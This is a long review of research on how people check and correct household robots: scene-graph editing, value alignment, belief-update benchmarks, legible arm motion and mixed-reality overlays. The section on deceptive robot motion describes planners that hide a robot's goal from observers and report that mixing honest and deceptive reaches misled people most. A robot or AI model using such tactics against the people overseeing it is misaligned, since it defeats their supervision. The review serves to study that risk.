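In *Happily Error After* (Wozniak, Stower and colleagues, 2023), 56 people had to work out for themselves which object a robot arm had missed. A hammer, a screwdriver and a toy banana lay in front of the arm, and the researchers made it overlook one in every trial. Participants compared a virtual copy of the table with camera images and added the missing object from a menu. They then watched a virtual arm pick up the object before sending the same movement to the real arm.

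Each person used both a virtual reality headset and an ordinary screen. In the practice trial, adding the missing object took 81 seconds on average with the headset and 35 seconds on the screen. People got faster with the headset over the next three trials but not with the screen, and most preferred the headset. The search was easy, though, because they always knew that exactly one of three objects was missing.

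Many participants also adjusted objects that the robot had already detected, and many tried to rotate objects, although the robot used only a box around each one and didn't need the exact angle. They were apparently trying to make the virtual table look like the real one, and the display did not show which differences affected the robot.

A study at a technology museum in Vienna came closer to Maria's situation, because the robot's errors occurred naturally and many rounds had none. In *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task* (2024), 31 visitors each arranged six objects, such as tape and wood glue, on a set of shelves. Pepper, a humanoid robot with a tablet on its chest, scanned the shelves and reported each object's location. It did this once by speech, once with a picture on the tablet and once with both, and each time asked whether the report was correct. If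 the visitor said no, it scanned again.

The researchers counted the visitors' judgements as correct in 84 of the 93 rounds, or 90.3%. That figure combines errors caught with sound reports approved, but the paper's list of cases allows a rough separation:

| What happened | Rounds |
|---|---|
| The robot's record had errors, and the visitor identified them | 31 |
| The record had errors, and the visitor reported only some of the problems | 3 |
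| The record had errors, and the visitor reported none | 4 |
| The record was sound, and the visitor reported no error | 41 |
| The record was sound, but the visitor reported another real fault, such as misheard speech | 12 |
| The record was sound, and the visitor reported a fault that was not a detection error | 2 |

By this count, visitors fully identified the errors in 31 of 38 faulty rounds, or about 82%, and false alarms about the record were rare. But in 7 of those 31 rounds, the visitor told Pepper that its report was correct and mentioned the error only on a questionnaire afterwards. Perhaps these visitors saw no point in correcting Pepper, since it could not move the objects. In a kitchen, the robot would have treated their confirmation as permission to go ahead.

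Five of the nine misjudgements came after speech alone, two after the picture, and two after the combination. These numbers are too small to rank the three formats. In one of the speech cases, Pepper left out three of the six objects, and the visitor still confirmed the report. On the video, the visitor told a researcher that objects were missing but that what the robot had said about the others was right. "Is this correct?" is a poor question about an incomplete list, because everything on the list can be true. Asking whether anything is missing would probably be better.

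Of the 31 visitors, 23 preferred speech and picture together, seven preferred the picture alone and one preferred speech alone. The conditions made it easier for visitors to notice the robot's mistakes. They had put the six objects on the shelves moments earlier, and 11 of the 24 whose interviews the researchers analysed said they had been testing the robot, for example by placing one object behind another. Maria would be checking far more objects, many of which she put away weeks ago, and she would probably be thinking about coffee rather than testing the robot.

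### Adding an action the robot never learned

A robot's record can also include how to do tasks, and this part can be wrong even when every object has the right label. In 2018, Liu, Zhang and colleagues showed how a user could correct it in a robot that opened bottles (*Interactive Robot Knowledge Patching using Augmented Reality*).

The robot, a two-armed Baxter, stored its skill at opening lids as an and-or graph. An "and" node lists steps to perform in order. An "or" node lists alternatives, and the robot picks one using stored probabilities. One path through the graph was to approach the lid, grasp it, twist, let go, turn the gripper back, grasp, twist again and pull. The robot had learned the skill from 20 recordings of people's hand movements. Child-proof lids also need a downward push, which was missing from the graph because the recordings captured movement but not force.

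The user wore a HoloLens, a headset that overlays images on the real world. It displayed the graph, the robot's current step, and arrows for the gripper's force. When the robot failed to open a child-proof bottle, the arrows showed that it was barely pressing down. The user could then drag a virtual gripper downwards to define a "push" action and add it to the graph as an alternative to twisting.

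| Bottle | Success before the change | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lid | 90% | 80% |
| Child-proof lid 1 | 30% | 90% |
| Child-proof lid 2 | 20% | 70% |
| Child-proof lid 3 | 20% | 70% |

All the rates are multiples of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts per bottle. If so, a single failed attempt could account for the drop for the ordinary lid.

The repair worked, but the diagnosis came after the robot had failed. Every step in the original graph was sensible, so someone reading it beforehand would have had to think of child-proof lids and notice that the push was missing. The force arrows would not have helped, because there was no force to display until the robot touched the bottle. Liu and colleagues did not run a user study, so it's unclear whether anyone but a roboticist would have spotted the problem. A follow-up, *Patching interpretable And-Or-Graph knowledge representation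 using augmented reality* (2021), includes experiments in which explanations based on the graph fostered more trust in people than other explanations did, but this doesn't show that people could have found the missing push.

People may also not keep up the effort of teaching a robot. In *Train your robot in AR*, participants used augmented reality glasses to teach a robot simple tasks in a virtual kitchen. They found the system engaging, but few returned for later sessions.

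### Correcting what the robot is trying to achieve

Goals are harder to correct than labels, because people often can't say exactly how much one goal matters to them compared with another. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) studied this in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, using a browser game in which a player commands three simulated robot scouts. The scouts must cross an unknown map while balancing four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring and collecting resources. Only the player knows how much each goal matters. The scouts start by weighting each goal at 25%.

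In each round, every scout proposes a route, and the player accepts or rejects it. The software infers the player's weights from these answers, using the following probability that the player accepts a proposal:

P(accept) = exp(β θ·f₁) / [exp(β θ·f₁) + exp(β θ·f₀)]

Here θ is the list of weights, f₁ is the expected result for each goal with the proposal, f₀ is the same without it, and β reflects how consistently the player chooses the better option. Suppose a route would gain 4 points for time and lose 4 for exploration, and β is 1. A player who weights the two goals equally has a 50% chance of accepting. A player who gives time a weight of 60% and exploration 10% has a net gain of 2 points and accepts about 88% of the time. So if the player accepts, the software shifts its estimate of the weights towards time.

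The software also assumes that the player is trying to teach. Three proposals allow eight combinations of answers, and the software assumes the player chose the one that would bring the scouts' weights closest to the true ones.

The researchers analysed data from 135 students in three equal groups. One group saw only the proposed routes. The second also saw a brief reason for each route, for example that it was among the best for saving time. The third also saw what the scout was giving up and how its estimated weights were changing. The scouts' software worked the same way for all three groups, so any difference in what it learned had to come from the students' answers.

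The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Agreement between the scouts' ranking of the goals and the true ranking was about 0.2 without explanations, 0.4 with brief ones and 0.5 with full ones. Explanations helped people correct the robots' goals, but the difference between brief and full ones was not significant, so a sentence per proposal seems to have been enough.

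Full explanations gave players a more accurate idea of what the scouts currently valued, but players did not correct the scouts measurably better. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the game may already have taken up players' attention, or that accept and reject buttons were too crude for them to use what they had learned. Full explanations also made the game longer, at 32.3 minutes on average compared with 22.5 for the brief version, over about the same number of rounds. They made no significant difference to trust.

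The second suggestion points to a possible improvement, which is to let players control the scouts' weights with sliders. Players regularly moved sliders to show what they thought the weights were, but the researchers used these answers only for measurement. With control over the weights, a player who noticed a wrong priority could have changed it directly, much as a SynergAI user changes a label. That would work only if people can put numbers on their priorities, which the players could do because the game had given them the numbers.

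### Whose correction should the robot accept?

Each of these systems takes corrections from one user, but a household has several. Maria might tell the robot that the blue mug is hers, and an hour later her husband might tell it that the mug isn't hers. The SynergAI paper doesn't describe a rule for resolving conflicting edits, so presumably the latest one would stand.

*A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (Bezerra and Yamazaki, 2026) tests how software handles conflicting reports from robots and sensors rather than people. In each of 350 artificial scenarios, the software receives reports, one at a time, about whether something, such as a gauge, is normal or faulty. Some contradict earlier reports, some are out of date and some come from unreliable sources. After each report, the benchmark compares the software's belief with a calculated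 correct one.

The calculation discounts a source's confidence according to its reliability:

effective accuracy = 0.5 + (confidence − 0.5) × reliability

Suppose one sensor reports with 90% confidence that the gauge is normal but has a reliability of 0.5, and another reports with 80% confidence that it is faulty and has a reliability of 1. Their effective accuracies are 70% and 80%. If the two states were equally likely beforehand, the gauge is about 63% likely to be faulty, even though the more confident sensor reported that it was normal.

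Bezerra and Yamazaki compared several simple rules for combining reports:

| Rule | Correct beliefs | Kept the right belief despite weak contrary evidence | Changed its belief when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report equally | 63.1% | 33.3% | 65.5% |
| Give confident reports more weight | 76.8% | 66.7% | 78.6% |
| Give recent reports more weight | 81.5% | 66.7% | 85.7% |
| Give reliable sources more weight | 85.6% | 100% | 85.6% |

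Simply believing the latest report did worst on the benchmark's main score, which measures how close the software's probabilities stay to the correct ones. The researchers point out that the correct answers depend on reliability, so the success of the reliability rule is less informative than it looks.

They also tested four small language models, all far weaker than the best current ones. With three of the evidence formats, the accuracy of one model, Qwen-7B, fell to 20–25% after the third report, then recovered to 62–81% after the fourth. A test that checked only the final belief would miss this drop, but a robot that acted after the third report would usually have acted on a false belief.

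Telling the model where reports came from did not consistently help. In the scenarios where reliability mattered, removing this information raised the share of correct beliefs by 20 percentage points but slightly lowered the main score. A household robot that stores who said what may therefore still need an explicit rule for using that information.

Giving one party the final say also has drawbacks. When the researchers let a fixed set of rules overrule the model's choice of action, the rules replaced a defensible choice in 49% of cases and corrected an unjustified one in only 14%. Their test for defensibility was lenient, but they reasonably conclude that a checker should sometimes accept a proposal or abstain. The same could apply to a person editing a robot's scene graph, who may be wrong when the robot is right.

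The benchmark gives each source's reliability as a number, but nobody has such numbers for the members of a family. Reliability also depends on the subject. Maria is a better source than any camera on which mug is hers, but a recent camera image is better evidence of whether the mug is still on the shelf. To use this distinction, the robot would need to record who or what supplied each entry, and when. Chen and colleagues define the nodes in SynergAI's graph as holding only a position, a size and attributes.

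## Legible motion: reading a robot arm's goal from how it moves

When the robot fetches her mug, Maria will often be watching only its arm, with the kitchen graph closed. If she can tell early which mug the arm is reaching for, she can stop it without looking at a screen.

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) gives a mathematical account of legible motion, which reveals a robot's goal to an observer who doesn't know it. Legible motion can conflict with predictable motion, which is what an observer who knows the goal would expect.

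### From half a movement to a goal

The model assumes that people expect a robot to move efficiently. It measures inefficiency as a cost, C, which in the simplest version is

C = ½ ∫ (speed)² dt

For a movement of fixed duration, the cheapest path is a straight line at constant speed.

Suppose the robot's hand started at S and has reached Q. Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is heading for a goal G:

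P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) × P(G)

P(G) is the prior, meaning how likely the observer thought G was before the hand moved. For the other term, the model assumes that a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. With an approximation for the paths the hand might still take, this gives

P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × [exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))] × P(G)

V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The fraction compares the cost of reaching G via the path so far with the cost of going straight there. A goal therefore becomes less probable if the path so far is a detour on the way to it.

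Here is an example with invented numbers. The arm is reaching for the blue mug, which is beside the white one. Reaching either mug from the start has a cost of 10 units, and the observer initially thinks both are equally likely to be the goal. One path goes directly to the blue mug, and the other swings out on the side away from the white one.

| Movement completed | Direct path: cost left to blue / white | Direct path: probability of blue | Curved path: cost left to blue / white | Curved path: probability of blue |
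|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.5 / 7.7 | 55% | 7.9 / 9.3 | 80% |
| 50% | 5.0 / 5.8 | 69% | 5.4 / 7.6 | 90% |
| 75% | 2.5 / 4.5 | 88% | 2.6 / 5.6 | 95% |

The cost of the path so far is the same for both mugs and cancels out, so the probability depends only on the difference in remaining cost. A quarter of the way along the direct path, the difference is 0.2, and the probability of blue is 1/(1 + e^−0.2), or 55%. At the same stage of the curved path, the difference is 1.4, which gives 80%.

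The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The function f(t) gives more weight to early moments, because the goal is obvious by the end of any movement. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration of the movement. In the example, the three rows get weights of 3, 2 and 1, so the direct path scores 0.65 and the curved path scores 0.86.

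The curved path is also less efficient. If its total cost is 11 units and the direct path's is 10, the model implies that an observer who knows the goal would find the curved path only about 37% (e^−1) as likely as the direct one. This is why the most legible path is usually not the most predictable one.

The prior matters a great deal for supervision. The example assumed an observer with no expectations, but Maria has asked for the blue mug and probably assumes that she will get it. Suppose she is 90% sure that the robot is reaching for the blue mug, but it is reaching for the white one, along the mirror image of the same paths. With the direct path, she would put the probability that it is reaching for the white mug at 12% after a quarter of the movement, 20% at the halfway point and 45% after three quarters. With the curved path, she would put it at 31%, 50% and 69%. Legible motion would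 help her notice the mistake sooner, but she would still notice it later if she trusted the robot more.

### How much exaggeration is too much

Because the cost of the motion so far cancels out, the legibility score never penalises a wider swing. In a longer account of this work, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) show that with two goals, an arm that maximises the score can move in arbitrarily strange ways. They therefore limit C and call the paths within the limit a "trust region", because outside it the model of the observer stops being believable.

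In a test of the limit, 297 people each watched a dot move towards one of two targets and stopped the video when they knew which one. Legibility improved as the limit rose from its minimum to 40, but not as it rose further to 320. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a movement. With a limit of 320, they were less confident of the goal than with 40, and more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither target. In a kitchen, Maria might therefore stop a robot that is reaching for the right mug because she thinks the robot is broken.

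### Testing the model on people

The original experiment tested whether predictability and legibility conflict. The researchers recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm reaching for one of two objects close together. The dot, robot and human arm each had a direct path and a curved one.

Some participants imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated how well the video matched it on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the direct path 0.8 points higher than the curved one. Others stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and scored higher for earlier correct answers. The curved path averaged 6.75 and the direct path 5.73, while random guesses at random times would have averaged 2.5. Both differences were statistically significant but small. The choice of path accounted for about 2% of the variation in each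 case.

HERB was an exception, because people did not find its direct path more predictable than its curved one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to grasp the bottle from above. The mathematics depends on a cost function that matches the observer's expectations, which apparently vary from person to person when the machine is unfamiliar.

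*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) moved the test from videos to a real robot. Eighteen people filled tea orders with it. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the person had to work out which one and collect ingredients of the same colour. Each person worked with legible, predictable and "functional" motion. Functional motion reaches the goal without hitting anything but may twist about on the way. All three kinds of motion took the same amount of time.

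The study mainly measured coordination time, which ran from the robot's first movement until the person identified the cup. When the cups stood close together, it was 33% shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 people were faster. When the cups were far apart, there was no difference, because a direct reach was clear enough. Functional motion did much worse than either, though the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible examples of it.

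Total task time did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion. Some people identified the cup early but then hesitated, looking back at the robot to check. Participants in the *Mirror Eyes* study similarly saw a wrong plate reflected in a robot's eyes but waited to see the arm's movement confirm it, so they did not benefit from the early warning.

People also revised their expectations to fit whichever motion had helped them. They tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable, and some described the direct reach as inefficient. But when 16 other people watched videos without having to infer a goal, they chose the direct reach as the motion they expected about 70% of the time. Ratings of predictability partly reflected how easy the task had been, which is another reason to be careful with questionnaires.

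The tea study measured how quickly people understood the robot's goal, which Maria has to understand before she can object to it. It didn't measure whether people object. The robot never reached for a wrong cup, and the participants could not have known if it had, because the cup it chose defined the order.

### Putting legibility into a shared controller

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies legible motion to a robot that has no goal of its own and has to guess the user's. In shared autonomy, the controller blends a person's commands with the robot's own movements towards a goal it has inferred. Someone with limited use of their hands might push a joystick towards a shelf, and the robot would infer which mug they want and help the arm get there. If the arm reaches straight towards two neighbouring mugs, the user can't tell which one the robot has chosen, so they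 have to keep steering in case it is wrong.

The earlier method plans a whole path in advance, which is impractical when the user may push the joystick in a new direction at any moment. Liu and colleagues instead score each small movement *a*, 30 times a second:

L(a) = log π(a | θ*) − log max π(a | θ)

θ* is the goal the robot estimates to be most likely, and π(a | θ) is the probability that a person heading for goal θ would make movement *a*. The maximum is over all the other goals, so the score compares θ* with the goal an observer would most easily confuse with it. If someone heading for the blue mug is four times as likely to make a movement as someone heading for the white one, that movement scores log 4, or about 1.4. A movement that is equally likely for both goals scores 0.

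The controller then chooses the movement that maximises

λL(a) + Q(a)

where Q is the distance left to θ* after the movement, with a minus sign so that shorter is better. The weight λ sets how much directness the controller gives up for clarity. At λ = 0 the result is ordinary shared autonomy. The robot also takes more of the control as it becomes more confident and gets closer to the goal, and takes over completely when the user lets go of the joystick.

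In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two neighbouring targets. Each person did five trials at each of three settings. Halfway through each of these trials, the program paused and the person said whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred. They gave the ratings out of 10 after separate trials without pauses.

| | Standard (λ = 0) | Medium legibility (λ = 5) | High legibility (λ = 10) |
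|---|---|---|---|
| Said that the robot had understood them | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Correctly named the target it had inferred | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| Average rating for intuitiveness | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| Average rating for collaboration | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

With two targets, guessing would be right half the time, so people learned almost nothing from the standard motion. Medium legibility was enough to fix this. High legibility further raised ratings for intuitiveness but not for collaboration, and some participants found the robot too assertive.

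The 96% and 99% do not measure how often people catch a robot's mistake. Participants knew which target they wanted, so whenever the robot had understood them, they could name its target correctly just by assuming that it had. Only the trials in which the robot was wrong could show whether people catch a mistake, and the results do not separate those from the trials in which it was right.

Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 cm apart, with λ set to 0 or 1. With legible motion, they pushed the joystick 27% less, and the average rating for intuitiveness rose from 5.08 to 8.25, but the movement took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9. The researchers did not pause the arm to ask people about its goal, partly for safety, so they could only infer from the reduced steering that people had understood the goal.

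Steering less helps only when the robot has the right goal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test confident wrong guesses, which legible motion could make more obvious but also harder to ignore. When the robot was fully confident and close to its goal, the controller weighted the user's command at 20%. A user who noticed the mistake late might have to steer against the arm until its inference changed.

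### What Maria can't learn from the arm

Every formula above compares a fixed list of candidate goals, and the results hold only if the observer has the same list in mind. If Maria is thinking only about two mugs and the robot is reaching for a sugar bowl behind them, the curve in its path meant to distinguish the bowl from the mugs may just look odd to her.

More possible goals also leave less room for exaggeration. With three mugs in a row, the most legible path to the middle one is the direct one, because a swing to either side would suggest the mug on that side. Dragan and Srinivasa describe this case. Liu and colleagues leave cluttered scenes and objects lined up in the same direction as open problems, and a kitchen shelf usually has both.

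How legible a motion is also depends on where the observer stands. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, by Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, points out that earlier planners implicitly assumed an observer who could see the robot's whole configuration at all times. Maria sees the arm from one side of the kitchen. A swing that is clear from behind the robot could be almost invisible to someone looking along the shelf.

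Even perfectly legible motion shows only the robot's goal, not the belief behind it. If the arm is obviously heading for the white mug, Maria can stop it, but she can't tell why it chose that mug. The graph may list the white mug as hers or the blue one as a vase, or the software may have ignored the word "my". Each fault needs a different correction, so she would still have to open the record to find the cause. If she only presses stop, the robot may make the same mistake tomorrow.

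The warning also comes late, because the robot has to be moving before she can read its goal. An arm as slow as the one in Liu and colleagues' test would leave her about eight seconds after the first quarter of the reach, which is plenty of time to save a mug. A faster arm would leave much less. The reach is also often the last part of a long plan, so by then the robot may already have driven to the wrong room or pushed other cups aside. A path projected in advance could warn her before this happens.

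### The same mathematics in reverse

A robot that can calculate what an observer will infer can also mislead the observer. Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2014), in *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion*, used the same model of the observer to generate motion that conceals the robot's goal. Instead of maximising the probability of the true goal along the path, the robot minimises it:

minimise ∫ P(G* | path up to t) dt

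With two mugs, this is the same as moving legibly towards the wrong one and turning at the end. The journal version, *Deceptive robot motion* (Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa, 2015), compares this strategy with switching back and forth between the goals and with staying midway between them for as long as possible. Exaggerating the motion towards the wrong goal fooled the most people. In a test with a real robot arm, people who watched videos of the exaggerated motion were also wrong about the goal significantly more often than people who watched a direct reach.

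Twelve people then played a game in which they had to grab a bottle before the robot did. After two honest practice rounds, the robot reached deceptively. The players then rated it less trustworthy, but five of the twelve did not think the deception was intentional. Three of these five gave a mechanical explanation, for example that the arm had to stretch in that direction first.

People can learn to distrust a robot, but only if it deceives them consistently. In an online study with 51 people and six rounds, a robot using the exaggerated strategy fooled everyone in the first round and far fewer people by the last. A robot that mixed deceptive reaches with honest ones deceived people most effectively overall, because they kept believing it.

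Maria's robot is more likely to deceive her by accident than by design. An arm that swings left to avoid the kettle may look as though it is reaching for the mug on the left. In the tea study, some people felt "tricked" by the functional motion, although its planner took no account of observers. A planner could use the model to calculate the probability of the true goal along each candidate path and reject paths that would mislead someone watching.

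People's readiness to make excuses for a robot's movements is a problem for supervision, whether or not the robot intends anything. If Maria sees the arm move towards the wrong mug and assumes that it needs room to turn, she has dismissed a warning of the mistake.

### Motion compared with lights, speech and screens

A robot could also announce its goal instead of showing it through motion. The study by Schreiter and colleagues offers some evidence on how well this works. In it, a mobile robot signalled through lights or through a small humanoid mounted on top. The study did not include legible arm motion or a display screen, so any comparison with them is indirect.

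| Message | Understood from lights | Understood from the humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| About to turn | 33% | 77% |
| Asking for attention | 39% | 85% |
| Error | 77% | 91% |

The turn signal is closest to Maria's problem because it shows what the robot will do next. Yellow lights swept along the robot like a car's indicator, and two thirds of the responses missed the meaning. To signal a turn, the humanoid turned its head, pointed and said "Turning left". Red lights worked much better for errors, presumably because people already associate red with a fault. A reach towards a mug has a similar advantage over a coloured light, since nobody has to learn a code to understand it.

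People seem to have relied heavily on speech to understand the humanoid. When an obstacle blocked the robot, 54% of people recognised its message as an error if it spoke, and 28% if it only gestured. For flashing red lights, the figure was 77%. The scoring was a little harsh on the humanoid because it counted "tried to get attention" as wrong, which was a reasonable answer when the robot was asking someone to clear the way. Still, gestures alone left people unsure what the robot meant, and the same may be true of an exaggerated reach, since it is also a kind of gesture.

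Schreiter and colleagues found that people understood far less in a museum than online, especially from the lights. This is a reason to be cautious about the original legibility experiment, which used slowed-down online videos and found only small effects. The tea study found a clear benefit in person, but its participants had to watch the arm to do their own part of the task, so Maria may not get the same benefit if she is looking at her phone.

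Unlike motion or a screen, sound reaches someone who is looking elsewhere. Liu and colleagues argue that visual interfaces require extra hardware and divide the user's attention between the display and the task, so they use the robot's movement to convey its goal. A spoken "I'm getting the white mug" would need no screen either, and Maria would hear it before the arm moved. But the sentence has to match the planner's goal. If the robot announced the blue mug while reaching for the white one, the false announcement would give Maria less reason to watch the arm.

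## Mixed-reality overlays: checking a robot's path before it moves

Maria can infer the arm's goal from its movement only once it is moving. A mixed-reality headset could show her the path beforehand by drawing every position the arm will pass through over her view of the kitchen. If she notices that the elbow will knock the kettle off the counter, she can cancel the movement before it starts.

In this example, the robot has the right mug and the right goal, and only its path is bad. Paths are convenient for experiments because each one either leads to a collision or doesn't, so researchers can mark people's answers as right or wrong.

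### Will the arm hit the blocks?

In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) asked 32 novices whether each movement of a Baxter robot's arm would hit blocks on a table. All 14 movements had the same start and end points, so participants couldn't tell from the goal whether the arm would hit a block. The blocks partly hid one another, but participants could walk around to see them from other angles.

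Each person judged the same 14 movements under three conditions. With no display, the real arm moved, and the person pressed a button to stop it if they thought it was about to hit a block. In the other two conditions, the real arm stayed still and a display showed a model of it in a series of future poses, shaded from light to dark blue to show their order. One display was a monitor, which also showed the blocks as a cloud of points measured by a depth camera, and people turned the view with a mouse and keyboard. The other was a HoloLens headset, which showed the poses over the real table.

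| | No display | Monitor | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements right | 60% | 66% | 76% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.82 | 0.94 | 1.79 |
| Average time per judgement | not comparable | 19.4 s | 12.0 s |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 37.1 | 42.3 | 35.4 |
| "I could accurately predict collisions" (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |

People watching the real arm with a stop button did only a little better than chance, which is 50%. The monitor was not significantly better than no display in accuracy or sensitivity. The headset was significantly better than both the monitor and no display.

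The difference in sensitivity means that people using the headset were better at telling collisions from safe movements, not just more willing to press the button. With the headset's d′ of 1.79, a person with no bias toward either answer would catch about 81% of the collisions and wrongly flag about 19% of the safe movements. With the monitor's 0.94, the figures would be about 68% and 32%. These are illustrations, since the results don't give the two rates separately.

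The abstract makes the gains sound larger than they were. Its "62% decrease" in time is the 7.4 seconds saved divided by the time people took with the headset. As a share of the time they took with the monitor, the saving was 38%. The "16% increase" in accuracy is also relative. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points, and people using the headset still got about one judgement in four wrong.

The comparison with no display has a weakness because that condition always came first. By the time participants used the displays, they had practiced and had already watched the real arm make the same 14 movements, at least up to the point where they stopped it. The comparison between headset and monitor is fairer because Rosen and colleagues alternated the order of those two.

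Participants correctly favored the headset. All 32 enjoyed it most, and 30 preferred it for the task. Their opinions of the other two conditions were less reliable, since they rated having no display as much more usable than the monitor but were no more accurate without the monitor.

The experiment doesn't show exactly why the headset outperformed the monitor. Many participants found it awkward to move around the virtual robot with a mouse, and about a third said they liked being able to walk around the real one. But the monitor also showed the blocks only as a camera had measured them, while people wearing the headset could compare the path with the real blocks.

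### The kettle that is missing from the map

That second difference matters more in a kitchen than it did in the laboratory. A planner normally checks a path against its map of obstacles before accepting it. If the kettle is on the map, the planner routes the robot around it. The collisions left for Maria to catch are mostly with things that the map lacks or has in the wrong place.

If the kettle is missing from the map, a screen that draws the planned path inside that map will show the arm moving through empty space. Maria can't find the fault from this picture, because the display and the plan both rely on the same incorrect map. In the headset, she catches the fault because she can see the path running through the real kettle. The overlay itself contains no more information than the screen did.

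The monitor in the experiment showed fresh measurements instead of a stored map, but they came from a single camera near the robot, which could not have seen the far side of every block.

It is less dangerous for the map to include an object that is gone than to omit one that is there. If someone moved the kettle an hour ago and the map still shows it in its old place, the overlay will show the arm swinging around an empty spot. Maria may take this for a malfunction and stop a safe movement, which would count as a false alarm.

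A designer could make both errors easier to find by drawing the map's obstacles over the real ones, as well as drawing the path. Maria could then see that the kettle had no outline and was missing from the record, even if no path went near it. She would still need a way to add the kettle, which not every system for editing a robot's record provides.

People can't make this kind of check when an overlay shows something hidden from them. Gu et al. (2021), in *Seeing Thru Walls*, had 18 people fetch objects from either side of a T-junction while a mobile robot roamed the area. A headset drew the hidden robot through the wall, with an arrow for its planned direction. With the overlay, participants felt safer and did the task more efficiently. Sahin, Subramanian and Sahin, in *Using Augmented Reality to Enhance Worker Situational Awareness In Human Robot Interaction*, tested an overlay that helps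 workers predict where a robot's tool is when it enters their blind spot, and also report an improvement. Hidden areas are some of the most useful places for an overlay, but the user has to trust it there, because if the robot's estimate of its own position is a metre out, the user can't see that the drawing is wrong.

### Drones, phones and different ways to draw a plan

Overlays can show more than a robot's path. Walker, Hedayati and colleagues (2018), in *Communicating Robot Motion Intent with Augmented Reality*, designed overlays for flying robots, which have no face or arms to signal with. Gad's (2024) master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Robot Plan Visualization using Hololens2*, reproduces four of the designs, called NavPoints, Arrows, Gaze and Utilities. The interface could also include a small map of the drone's position or planned route relative to the user.

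These designs suit different jobs. An arrow or a gaze may be enough for someone working near a drone, who mainly needs to know whether it is coming their way. Checking whether the drone will hit a lamp requires the route itself, drawn at the right height and in the right place.

Maria is unlikely to put on a headset every time she wants coffee, but she probably has a phone. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* describes a 2026 study with Bowling Green State University. The overlay in the study runs on an ordinary Android phone. One mode marks a mobile robot's destination with a virtual pushpin, and another draws its planned route. A third shows a virtual copy of the robot making the journey, surrounded by a zone that people should stay out of.

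The researchers showed 58 people these scenes and asked them what the robot's goal was, whether particular objects would get in its way, and where a person could safely stand. The questions followed a standard method for measuring situational awareness, which covers what people perceive, whether they understand it and whether they can predict what comes next. Participants scored 86.5% on average and did especially well at recognising obstacles and safe areas. More than 96% said the overlay improved their understanding of the robot's intentions.

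NYU Tandon presents this as evidence that people became "significantly better" at anticipating the robot, but it does not mention a group that answered the questions without the overlay, so the size of any improvement is unclear. Some of the questions may have been easy without it, since a person who sees a robot driving towards a box in a corridor can often tell that the box is in the way. In the arm experiment, researchers found that the monitor had hardly helped by comparing it with a condition without a display, and a study of phones needs the same comparison.

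Unlike a headset, a phone also takes up a hand and shows the scene from the camera's position instead of the user's. Maria would have to remember to hold it up, and she would do that mainly when she already suspected a problem.

### Showing what the robot can't see

Overlays can also correct a person's beliefs about the robot. People tend to assume that a robot with a human-like head can see roughly what they would see in its place. Human vision covers more than 180 degrees horizontally, while the humanoid robot Pepper's camera covers 54.4. If Maria's mug is at the far end of the counter, she may ask for it without realising that the robot has never had it in view and has no record of it.

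Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2026), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, tested four ways of showing, through a headset, where the Pepper robot's field of view ends. Two changed the robot's face, by deepening its eye sockets or placing blocks beside its eyes. The other two marked the limit in the room, by extending panels from the eyes to the table or placing blocks on the table at the edges of the robot's view.

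The 41 participants needed four objects from Pepper's table to finish a model aeroplane. They asked Pepper to hand over each object they thought it could see, and said they would get the others themselves. Nobody told them whether they had guessed right. Each participant tried the plain robot and both changes to its face, and then one of the two designs that marked the room.

| Display | Guesses right | Average time | Average confidence (1 to 7) |
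|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 9.6 s | 5.7 |
| Deeper eye sockets | 85% | 11.0 s | 5.6 |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 71% | 9.5 s | 5.3 |
| Panels from eyes to table | 81% | 6.6 s | 6.2 |
| Blocks on the table | 95% | 11.4 s | 5.9 |

Without an indicator, people were right 66% of the time, hardly better than if they had ignored the robot's limits and assumed that Pepper could see everything. Two of the four objects were always in view, one was in view half of the time, and one never was, so that assumption would have been right about 62% of the time.

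The ranking of the designs is much less certain. Each person made one guess per design, and only about 20 people used each of the last two. The gap between 81% and 95% is the difference between four wrong guesses and one. Wang and colleagues tested whether people guessed better than chance with each design, which is easier to show than that one design beats another.

The panels were meant to cover the parts of the table that Pepper couldn't see, but they looked transparent because a headset like the HoloLens adds light to the wearer's view and can't block any. The participants who made the four wrong guesses took the panels for beams coming out of Pepper's eyes and concluded that it could see only what the beams touched, which is almost the opposite of what the panels meant. Their average confidence was 6.5 out of 7.

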